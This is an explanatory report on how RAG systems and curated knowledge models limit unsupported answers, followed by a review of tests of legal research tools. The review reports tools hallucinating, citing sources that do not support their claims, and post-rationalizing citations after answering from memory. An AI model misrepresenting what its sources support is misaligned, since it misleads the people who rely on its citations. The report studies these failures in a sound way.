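# Retrieval-augmented generation and curated knowledge models: how each limits unsupported answers, and what the evidence shows

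## How the two kinds of system produce an answer, and what counts as unsupported

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Training stores many facts in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model can often answer a question without outside help. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes the drawbacks of relying on the parameters alone. Models make up plausible answers and present them with full confidence. They cannot draw on private material that was not in the training text, such as a company's contracts or a hospital's records, and their knowledge stops at the date of training.

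In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. People build a curated knowledge model by writing or checking a subject's concepts, relations, facts and rules in a form that software can query or reason over. The software then works out the answer from those entries.

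RAG aims to limit unsupported answers by giving the language model evidence, but it depends on the model to stick to that evidence. A curated model can return only what follows from its entries, so it depends on those entries and on a correct reading of the question.

### Searching documents, then writing

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a retriever, which finds passages, to a generator, which writes. They called the generator's parameters its parametric memory and the searchable collection its non-parametric memory. An engineer can replace the collection with a newer one without retraining the generator, which was a large part of the appeal.

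Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into passages, usually called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives a typical range of 100 to 1,000 tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Li, Fu and colleagues point out in their survey *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) that larger chunks keep more context but bring in more noise, while smaller ones are more precise but take more computing.

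Next, a second model, the encoder, turns each chunk into a vector, or embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers or more. The encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. It processes each chunk separately, so if a chunk begins "these items" and the items are listed on the previous page, its vector won't reflect them unless a developer has added that information to the chunk.

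When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector as well and scores the chunks by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors (large systems use a fast approximate search to avoid scoring every chunk):

score(q, d) = cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. The dot product q · d multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The lengths |q| and |d| are each the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they are nearly at right angles. Lewis and colleagues ranked by the dot product alone, which gives the same order whenever all the vectors have length 1. The software keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, and Lewis and colleagues set k to 5 or 10 in training.

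Search engines ranked text this way long before embeddings, using vectors that count words and give more weight to rare ones. Word counts fail when the question and the document use different words for the same thing, a problem that embeddings largely solve. Many current systems run both kinds of search and merge the results.

The software then combines the k chunks, an instruction and the question into a prompt, the text that the language model receives. Jurafsky and Martin's example instruction is "Based on these texts, answer this question". Developers who worry about invented content add a stricter one. The prompt in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for instance, includes instructions to use only the retrieved passages and to flag insufficient evidence.

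Finally the model writes its answer token by token. If C stands for the chunks and the instruction, q for the question and t1, t2, t3 for the tokens of the answer, then

p(answer) = p(t1 | C, q) × p(t2 | C, q, t1) × p(t3 | C, q, t1, t2) × …

The chunks appear only after the conditioning bar, so they shift the probabilities of tokens. Nothing sets the probability of an unsupported token to zero, and what the model learned in training influences every term. Lewis and colleagues counted this as a strength, because their system could fall back on its training when Wikipedia lacked the answer, and could give a correct answer that none of the retrieved passages contained. The same property makes the design weak at limiting unsupported answers.

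Their original system also combined passages in a way that most later ones have dropped. In one version it estimated the probability of an answer y to a question x by weighting each retrieved passage z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over the k passages

Suppose the retriever gives one passage a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the generator gives the answer "1791" a probability of 0.9 with the first passage and 0.2 with the second. The answer's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Most current systems instead put all the passages into one prompt and leave the weighing to the language model.

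Developers have extended the basic pipeline in several ways. A reranker, usually a slower and more accurate model, reorders the chunks returned by the first search, but it cannot recover chunks the search missed. Multi-hop systems use the results of one search to phrase the next. In agent-based RAG, the system decides when to search and which collection to use. Many systems also have the model cite a passage for each factual statement, sometimes just by adding an instruction to the prompt.

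### Writing knowledge down as facts and rules

The simplest entry in a curated knowledge model is a fact that links two things by a named relation, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile". In *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues define a knowledge graph as a graph of data whose nodes represent things and whose edges represent the relations between them. These edges cannot express a general statement such as "all capitals are cities", which requires an ontology or rules. With those, software can derive that Santiago is a city even if nobody entered that fact.

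An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations allowed between them. *Intelligent Knowledge Mining Framework* (2025) gives the usual short definition, an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". A retailer's ontology might record that every laptop is a computer, that every computer is a product, and that a sale links a customer to a product on a date. A reasoner is a program that draws further conclusions from such statements. Modellers then add IF–THEN rules for the domain's day-to-day logic, and the ontology and rules together make up a knowledge base.

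Software uses such a model in three main ways. In the first, a program reasons over the model alone, as in an expert system, a design decades older than language models. The user supplies the facts of a case, and the program applies its hand-built knowledge base until it reaches a conclusion. Because it generates no free text, it cannot invent a fluent but unsupported statement, and it can list the rules behind its conclusion.

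A language model can also translate an ordinary question into a formal query, which a database executes exactly. SQL is a query language for databases of tables, and SPARQL is one for graphs. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early example, a 1961 program called BASEBALL that turned "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7" into a form with the team, month and day filled in and the place left blank, and then looked for the matching game. BASEBALL relied on hand-written grammar to translate questions. Language models now often do this step and can handle far more ways of phrasing a question, but the database still returns exactly what the query specifies, even if that isn't what the person meant.

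The remaining use of a curated knowledge model is to check an answer that a language model has already written. Software extracts the claims in the answer, compares them with the knowledge model's entries and rules, and blocks the answer or sends it back when they conflict. The software can check only the claims that it extracts and that the knowledge model covers.

In *OntoKG-EQ*, Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) describe a narrow, strict curated model. Their ontology for stock-market analysis admits a term only if one of five fixed families of questions requires it. SPARQL queries and rules compute each finding, and the system attaches the observations it is based on. Running a query twice on the same data gives the same answer, but that answer can still be wrong. Nasir and colleagues acknowledge that consistency and completeness depend on correct observations and links.

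Curated knowledge models are easily confused with knowledge graphs that software extracts from text automatically. In the usual procedure, described in *All Relations Lead to Rome* (2026), a program splits the text into chunks and a language model pulls out the things and relations that fit a list of allowed types. Even if a person wrote that list, extraction errors stay in the graph and look like any other entry unless somebody checks the individual facts. According to *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026), language models now propose the types as well, although a person is still usually involved in building an ontology. Among well-known public graphs, volunteers built Wikidata, while the makers of DBpedia extracted it from Wikipedia.

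Other systems, often called GraphRAG, retrieve part of a graph and insert it into a language model's prompt. These are RAG systems that use a graph as their source. The model still writes the answer freely, and Nasir and colleagues describe the faithfulness of such answers as "estimated rather than guaranteed".

A system that searches a medical handbook or a legal commentary is doing RAG, even if experts wrote and checked every line. A program cannot reason over paragraphs as it can over rules. Jurafsky and Martin describe RAG answers as grounded in "some curated dataset", so a product described as "curated" may use either design.

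### One question through both designs

An invented shop has a return policy that runs to several pages. Page one allows customers to return goods within 30 days of purchase. Page two divides products into groups and puts computers, tablets and cameras in Group C. Page five gives the exception in one line: "Group C, seal broken: 14 days." A customer asks whether she can return a laptop that she bought 20 days ago and has opened. The correct answer is no, because the 14-day limit applies.

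A RAG system might handle the question like this. The splitter puts the 30-day rule, the list of groups, the Group C exception and a paragraph about receipts into separate chunks. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each vector has three numbers, with (3, 2, 1) for the question and (3, 2, 0) for the 30-day rule. Their dot product is 3×3 + 2×2 + 1×0 = 13, their lengths are √14 and √13, and the cosine is 13/√182, or about 0.96. If the other chunks are also given vectors, the scores are as follows.

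| Chunk | Vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule | (3, 2, 0) | 0.96 |
| Receipts | (2, 0, 1) | 0.84 |
| List of product groups | (1, 0, 2) | 0.60 |
| Group C exception | (0, 1, 3) | 0.42 |

With k set to 2, the prompt contains the 30-day rule and the paragraph about receipts. The model answers that the customer can return the laptop within 30 days of purchase if she has her receipt. This answer is fluent and matches the passages, but it is wrong. An instruction to flag insufficient evidence would probably not help, since neither passage indicates that an exception exists. Raising k to 3 would add the list of groups but still miss the exception. With k at 4, the prompt would contain all the pieces, but the model would have to connect them itself.

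The curated version starts with a person reading pages one, two and five together and writing down what they jointly mean:

```
A laptop is a computer. Computers belong to Group C.
Rule 1: IF the item is in Group C AND is opened
        THEN the limit is 14 days.
Rule 2: IF the item is in Group C AND is sealed,
        OR is in another group
        THEN the limit is 30 days.
Rule 3: IF the days since purchase exceed the limit
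        THEN refuse the return; OTHERWISE accept it.
```

The facts of the case are: laptop, opened, 20 days. The program finds that a laptop is a computer and so belongs to Group C, applies Rule 1 to get a limit of 14 days, and applies Rule 3 to refuse the return. If the shop keeps its limits in a database table, a language model could instead write a formal query such as

```
SELECT limit_days FROM return_limits
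WHERE product_group = 'C' AND opened = TRUE;
```

and the database would return 14.

Now suppose nobody entered laptops. The program then cannot link "laptop" to any product group, so neither Rule 1 nor Rule 2 applies, and a well-built system reports that it has no answer. Whether a system does this depends on how it treats missing statements. Under the open-world assumption, as *Ontological model identification based on data from heterogeneous sources* (2022) explains, a missing statement counts as neither true nor false. Under the closed-world assumption, the database is taken to hold every true statement, so a missing one counts as false. A closed-world program with a looser rule, "30 days unless the item is in Group C", would find no record of laptops in Group C, treat them as outside it, and wrongly accept the return. The customer would not see which assumption the program used.

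A different failure arises if the customer calls her laptop a notebook. A language model that translates her question might file it under stationery. Stationery is in Group A, so Rule 2 gives 30 days and the system accepts the return. The rules are correct and the program applied them correctly, but the language model made a translation error when it turned the question into formal facts. A list of the applied rules makes the answer look well founded, though a customer who sees "stationery" on it will spot the problem.

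### Faithful, accurate and hallucinated

The shop's wrong RAG answer shows the difference between accuracy and faithfulness, which people often confuse when they talk about reliable AI. An answer is accurate if it is right about the world or matches a reference answer written by testers. It is faithful to the degree that the material the system received supports it, whether or not that material is true. The laptop answer is inaccurate but entirely faithful to the two retrieved passages.

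An answer can also be true but unsupported by the retrieved text. Tay (2025), in *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, imagines a system that receives a passage giving the Eiffel Tower's height and completion date, 1889, and then answers that the tower is in Paris and dates from the late 19th century. Both claims are true, but the passage doesn't mention Paris, so the model must have supplied the location from its training. Tay argues that academic users should prefer answers that are faithful to the source over true but unsupported ones, because they can check a citation but not a model's memory.

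In this report, a hallucination is a false statement, or a false claim that a source supports a statement, presented as fact. Jurafsky and Martin define it as any response that is not faithful to the facts of the world. Li and colleagues also include content that conflicts with the user's instructions. Tay reports a common division between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source cannot confirm. The true statement about Paris is an extrinsic hallucination in that scheme, but not a hallucination for Jurafsky and Martin. Under this report's definition, it is a hallucination only if the system cites the passage as support for it. One study of legal research tools counts both false statements of law and false claims that a cited case supports a statement. Because definitions differ, hallucination rates from different studies may not be comparable.

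The usual score for faithfulness is a simple fraction. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, have a language model break an answer into short statements and then judge, for each statement, whether the retrieved text supports it. The score is

F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that the text supports. The Eiffel Tower answer contains two statements, one of them supported, so F = 1/2. The shop's wrong answer scores 1.

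A language model does the judging, so its mistakes affect the score. Tools also disagree about what to count. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies* points out that DeepEval, another scoring tool, looks for claims that contradict the supplied text. An answer given without any supplied text therefore gets nearly full marks, because there is nothing to contradict. By the same rule, the Eiffel Tower answer would score 1 instead of 1/2. Scorers may also differ on common-sense inferences. If a source gives the year a man became prime minister, Tay thinks most readers would say it supports the claim that he was born before that year, and a strict scorer might not.

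Faithfulness can mean that the source supports the answer or that the system derived the answer from the source, and the fraction measures only the first. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call the first sense citation correctness and keep "citation faithfulness" for a stricter standard. On their definition, a citation is faithful if the system retrieved the cited document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

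Wallat and colleagues give the example of a system asked for the capital of Germany. It retrieves a document stating that Berlin is the capital, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have read the answer there, or it may have produced "Berlin" from memory and then attached the nearest document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. The output looks the same in both cases, so a tester has to change the documents and see whether the answer changes. Khan and Bhuyan also report that a correct answer can come with a citation to a passage that played no part in producing it, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). Some systems are designed to write the answer first and look for supporting documents afterwards.

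Post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then cites a document that agrees, hides where the system would fail. A model that ignores its documents on an easy question may ignore them on a hard one, where its memory is wrong. Curated models have an advantage here because the rules a program uses to derive a conclusion, or the rows a database returns for a query, are the actual grounds of the result. They lose this advantage if a language model rewrites the result for the user and adds to it, and a false entry can still produce a false answer.

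### Counting errors when a system can decline

A system that declines to answer makes no claims. In the faithfulness fraction such a response is 0/0, which has no value, and scorers must decide whether to drop it, count it as perfect or count it as a failure. The same difficulty runs through error rates generally, and three quantities are enough to keep it under control:

coverage = questions answered / questions asked

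error rate per answer = wrong answers / questions answered

error rate per question = wrong answers / questions asked

The last of these equals the first multiplied by the second. Consider two imaginary systems that face the same 100 questions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 17 | 2 |
| Right answers | 83 | 38 |
| Coverage | 100% | 40% |
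| Error rate per answer | 17% | 5% |
| Error rate per question | 17% | 2% |

An advertiser could truthfully claim an error rate of 5%, or even 2%, for B against A's 17%, without mentioning that B gave fewer than half as many right answers. Which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Count a right answer as +1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −c. A then scores 83 − 17c and B scores 38 − 2c, and the two are equal when c = 3. B is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. That could easily be true for questions about drug doses but is rarely true for trivia questions.

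B's lower error rate per answer may also be partly due to which questions it answered. If all 17 of A's mistakes were on the 60 questions that B declined, then A made no mistakes on the 40 that both answered, while B made two. Only a comparison on the same questions would show this.

A system is right to refuse a question when its material doesn't contain the answer, but wrong to refuse when it does. Tay describes a leaderboard that measures the two cases separately. One set of questions comes with texts that do not contain the answer, so any reply other than a refusal counts as invention. A second set comes with texts that do contain it, so any refusal counts against the system. Without the second set, a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

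A curated model's coverage depends mainly on what people have entered. A RAG system can produce some answer to almost any question, and its coverage falls mainly when developers instruct or train it to decline.

### Where each design can fail

A RAG system can go wrong at these points:

- The search misses the passage that matters, or ranks it below the cut-off.
- The search returns passages that are irrelevant, out of date or false, and the model follows them.
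- The model misreads a good passage or adds content from its own memory.
- The answer cites a passage that does not support it, or one that the model did not use.

A curated knowledge model has weak points of its own:

- Nobody has entered the fact or rule that the question needs.
- An entry is wrong, or was right once and has gone out of date.
- A translation error turns the question into the wrong query or the wrong facts.
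- A language model misstates a correct result when it puts it into words.
- As a check on another system's answer, the model overlooks claims outside its scope.

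## Legal research tools that answer from case-law databases

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Their databases hold court decisions, statutes and regulations, and flag decisions that later courts have rejected. Between October 2023 and January 2024, the companies released three chat tools that use RAG to answer legal questions. Two retrieve from these databases, and one from practice guides written by lawyers. The tools arrived at a time of concern about AI in legal work, because a New York lawyer had faced sanctions in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

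Companies that sell legal research tools presented RAG as the remedy for hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought, promised that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". None of them published test results to support these claims.

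In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, gave the same questions to three RAG products and to closed-book GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model answering without retrieved documents. The RAG products were LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. None of the four systems answers by reasoning over a curated knowledge model, so the study leaves open how one would have done.

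### How the researchers built and graded the test

The researchers wrote or adapted most of the 202 questions themselves and took the rest from existing sources, such as practice questions for the bar exam. They registered the set publicly on 22 March 2024, before running it, so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only the questions that the tools got wrong. The questions fall into four groups:

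- General research (80 questions) covers bar exam problems, well-known rules and doctrines, and how one Supreme Court decision treated another. A typical question asks for the four factors of fair use in copyright law.
- Questions specific to a jurisdiction or time (70) concern issues on which federal appeals courts disagree, law that has recently changed, and the local rules of particular courts.
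- False-premise questions (22) contain a mistake. One asks for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached somebody's solar panels.
- Factual recall (30) asks who wrote an opinion, when a court decided a case, or how to cite it.

The researchers pasted each question into a fresh conversation in each product. They told GPT-4 to answer precisely, to cite cases, and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". These instructions made its answers easier to compare with the legal tools' answers. They probably also led GPT-4 to answer questions it might otherwise have declined, which would make the legal tools look better by comparison.

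People with legal training then graded every answer. They marked an answer as incorrect if it contained any false statement, even a minor one, and as a refusal if the tool declined to answer or replied with something irrelevant. For correct answers, they also checked the citations. For example, if a tool correctly says that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right, the answer is grounded. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning, the answer is misgrounded because the source does not support the claim. If it cites nothing, the answer is ungrounded.

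Magesh and colleagues derived three outcomes from these marks. An answer is hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, accurate if it is correct and grounded, and incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded. This standard is stricter than the faithfulness fraction. A faithful summary of a decision that a higher court has since overruled gets full marks on the faithfulness fraction but counts as a hallucination here.

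To check the grading, a fourth person marked 48 of the answers without seeing the original marks and agreed on the outcome in 85% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77. That is good for legal grading, but two careful graders would still disagree on about one answer in seven.

### What the tools got right and wrong

The published counts give these results for the 202 questions:

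| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three products hallucinated on fewer questions than GPT-4 did, but for the two Thomson Reuters products, most of that advantage comes from answering less often. When incomplete answers are excluded, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were wrong nearly as often as GPT-4, which had no documents to draw on, and Magesh and colleagues found no significant difference. Only Lexis+ AI did clearly better when it answered, and it was also the only product that gave more accurate answers than GPT-4.

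The share of hallucinated answers varied a good deal with the type of question:

| Group | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research (80) | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Jurisdiction or time (70) | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise (22) | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Factual recall (30) | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

The biggest gap is in factual recall, where GPT-4 had to identify from memory who wrote obscure opinions and got 9 of 30 right. Lexis+ AI got 15 right and hallucinated once. On the other 14, it declined to answer or left out the citation. Westlaw's tool got only 2 right, although its database presumably holds the judge's name and the year for most of these cases. A formal query to a table of cases would easily answer such questions, provided someone had entered the case.

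The pattern reversed on the 22 questions with false premises, where GPT-4 hallucinated on 2, Lexis+ AI on 4 and Westlaw's tool on 5. These numbers are too small to rank the tools, but there is no sign that retrieval helped. The results on the 20 questions about well-established rules are more surprising. Lexis+ AI answered all of them accurately and GPT-4 hallucinated on one, while Westlaw's tool hallucinated on nine. The researchers believed that Westlaw's tool also ran on GPT-4. If so, it did worse on familiar law than a model of the same family did without retrieval.

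Magesh and colleagues think the length of the answers is part of the reason. Westlaw's averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and one false statement anywhere is enough to fail an answer. A rough calculation shows how much length could explain. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a constant rate per word, stretching its answers to 350 words would raise its error rate per answer from 21% to

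1 − (1 − 0.21)^(350/219) ≈ 0.31

or 31%. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length could account for a little under half of the gap. It cannot explain Ask Practical Law AI, which wrote the shortest answers and had the highest error rate of the three products when it did answer.

### Two failures traced to their source

Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist. It answered that this paragraph, in Rule 4007, makes the deadlines for creditors to argue that a debt should survive bankruptcy "jurisdictional". A court loses its power to hear a matter once a jurisdictional deadline has passed, even if the other side never objects. In 2004 the Supreme Court held in *Kontrick v. Ryan* that deadlines under a closely related provision are not jurisdictional.

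The researchers think the claim came from a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that the tool had retrieved and that *Kontrick* has probably made obsolete. If so, the search supplied an outdated decision, and the model then presented one court's view as the wording of the federal rules. Filtering out old decisions might have prevented this answer, but the model could still confuse a judge's opinion with the text of a rule in other answers.

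The other failure involved a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. Asked for his notable opinions, Lexis+ AI returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision of a federal court in Virginia. The search probably retrieved it because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in the order of about 900 words, which would put the document's vector close to the question's. The model then treated Wilgarten as real and credited him with the case, but its description suggested that a Judge Ellis had written it. Judge Brinkema wrote the order, which courts had hardly ever cited.

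Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both test questions about Wilgarten. GPT-4, which had no retrieved documents to mislead it, answered both correctly. A query for that name in a register of federal judges would have returned no rows, but a vector search by default returns the nearest documents even when none is relevant. A RAG system therefore has to detect that they are irrelevant.

Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved. They could see which documents the search returned but not which passages reached the model, so their diagnoses are informed guesses, and one answer can have several causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, in which the tool found relevant material but misread it, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. Inapplicable authority,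 their term for sources from the wrong court, the wrong statute or an overruled case, contributed to between 23% and 38% of each tool's hallucinations. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistake, contributed to 6% or fewer.

Many of the misreadings are basic. Westlaw's tool reported that the Supreme Court had ruled a policy on broadcast swearing "arbitrary and capricious" when the Court had ruled the opposite. In another answer, it presented a defendant's position, which the court was only describing, as the court's own. It also stated that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

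The tool also discussed overruled cases without citing them. The researchers suspect that it writes its statements first and adds citations afterward, leaving out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard removes the sources for the claims that lawyers most need to check.

### Expert-written documents did not make expert answers

Ask Practical Law AI is the closest tool in the study to a curated system. It searches guides, checklists and articles rather than court decisions. There are more than 90,000 of these documents, which Thomson Reuters says over 650 qualified lawyers have written and maintained. The tool's results suggest that careful human writing is not enough to keep unsupported content out of an answer.

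The tool declined to answer, or left its claims uncited, on more than 60% of the questions. Its narrow collection of articles explains much of this. Its responses were incomplete for all 20 questions about how one Supreme Court case treated another and all ten about the year of a decision. It did well when the articles matched the question, accurately answering 17 of the 20 questions on well-established rules, out of 40 accurate answers overall.

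Yet it hallucinated on 34 questions, about one in six, and in several of those cases the editors had stated the law correctly. Asked whether the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, allows a ban on buying guns for people under a domestic-violence restraining order, the tool answered yes. The article it cited described a federal ban on possession, but the next sentence explained that the Fifth Circuit had held that ban unconstitutional, which was true at the time. In another answer, the tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current and cited three articles, one with "Overturning of Roe" in its title, that all discussed the Supreme Court's decision to abandon the test.

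A knowledge base would have stored the gun ban and the Fifth Circuit's decision as linked entries, perhaps as a rule with an exception for that court, and a program applying the rule would have had to check the exception. Lawyers wrote the Practical Law articles, but they had no such control over how the language model used them. This difference between curated prose and a curated knowledge model is clearest when the law is changing. The tool answered only one of the 19 questions about disagreements between appeals courts accurately, and it hallucinated on seven.

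### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, a May 2024 preprint, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters protested that the researchers had used the wrong product. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), it said of Ask Practical Law AI that primary legal research was "not its intended use" and pointed to Westlaw's tool instead. In LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi pointed out that the "nearly zero" remark the researchers quoted referred to Westlaw's tool, which they had not tested.

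When asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise and attributed the dissent to her views on international copyright, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024). A law firm's knowledge officer put the same question to Westlaw's tool, which correctly replied that she had not dissented.

The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times. The company then granted it, and they ran the full set of questions between 23 and 27 May and published an updated version within days. They also rechecked every hallucination in the earlier results and found almost nothing to change. The company's objection was fair, but in the retest Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many hallucinated answers as Ask Practical Law AI, along with about twice as many accurate ones.

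Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied to the updated study that Thomson Reuters' internal tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers actually ask. Two lawyers had graded each answer, and a senior colleague had settled their disagreements. Dahn suggested that the researchers had included types of question that the company rarely or never sees. He did not name them, but he presumably meant the false-premise and factual-recall questions. Leaving out both groups raises Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to 37% (56 of 150 questions) and Lexis+ AI's from 17% to 19%. The remaining questions may still be harder than those lawyers ask on a typical day. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose difficult questions and do not offer their rates as estimates for ordinary use. Dahn published neither the questions nor the grades behind the 90%, so nobody outside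 the company can compare his figure with the study's.

LexisNexis said that the researchers had never contacted it and had defined hallucination broadly, and that its own data showed far fewer hallucinations. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), it said it promised "not perfection" but only that linked citations lead to real documents. The Wilgarten answer meets that standard, since *Luther v. Locke* is a real case. The researchers point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet it.

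LexisNexis's complaint about timing is stronger, because it released a second-generation version in late April 2024, after the tests. It also noted that its system finds documents using a knowledge graph and a citation network as well as text search. These features may help to explain why Lexis+ AI did best, but no one tested them separately. LexisNexis also advertised the results, saying its tool gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI.

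### Tests and court cases since 2024

The products have changed since then. LLRX's April 2026 commentary *Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters launched in August 2025. There seems to be no independent error rate for these current products to compare with the 2024 figures. Evidence of improvement comes mostly from other companies' tools.

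The largest test is *VLAIR* (2025), which the benchmarking company Vals AI ran in July 2025 on 200 questions from law firms, later dropping one as faulty. It compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. ChatGPT could search the web, so the test compared RAG over legal databases with RAG over the open internet, and no model answered without retrieval. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them.

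The legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi, one of the firms tested. The legal products scored six points higher on average for the quality of their sources. The AI tools beat the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions, but the lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question and got fewer scores of zero. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

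These scores suggest that RAG tools have become good at ordinary legal research, but they don't show how far hallucination has fallen. Vals AI gave partial credit, so an answer with one false detail could still earn points, whereas the 2024 study would have counted it as a hallucination. An accuracy of 80% therefore does not mean that one answer in five contained an error, although LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* interprets it that way. Vals AI also told the tools which jurisdiction to search, which removed some of the difficulty that led earlier products to make mistakes. When ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment, it said so and then answered from memory, sometimes earning partial credit.

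The list of participants is another weakness. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication and has a commercial relationship with at least one of the firms it tested. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. If vendors with poor scores are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will overstate the market's overall performance.

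In a randomized trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, 127 law students completed legal tasks with no AI, with Vincent AI (a legal tool that uses RAG), or with o1-preview (an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval). According to LLRX's summary, both tools made the students much more productive. Students using o1-preview produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI had about the same rate of hallucinations as students working without AI. Students could check and edit the tools' output, so the trial provides little evidence about the accuracy of unedited output.

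In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the conduct of Steven Howe, a lawyer who had used CoCounsel to draft two briefs in a criminal appeal. The judges first became suspicious because a file he had submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The briefs contained three quotations that do not appear in the sources cited, though the sources are real. The briefs also claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a longer sentence for a defendant's leadership role, when the court had upheld it. Howe conceded that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft.

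The court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal, and referred the matter for possible discipline. It cited the study by Magesh and colleagues to warn that errors can occur "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The judges also rejected the idea that Howe's conduct was excusable because the cases he cited were real. The researchers give a similar reason for counting misgrounded answers as hallucinations.

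A single case can't show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes. Howe's staff had uploaded documents from the trial court, and he then spent six hours adding to the draft. The judges did not establish whether the program searched Westlaw's case law as it wrote. The opinion documents a false quotation attached to a genuine source, in a brief that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* dates to October 2025. The 2024 tests had found the same kind of error, which a link to the real case does not reveal unless somebody reads the case.

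## Language models given missing, irrelevant or false documents

The researchers who tested the legal tools often had to guess whether the search or the model had caused an error. In controlled tests, experimenters avoid this problem by skipping the search, putting passages they chose into the prompt, and comparing the answer with what those passages contain.

None of these tests includes a curated knowledge model, but they are relevant to curated systems in which a language model puts a database's result into words, because that model must also keep to what its prompt contains.

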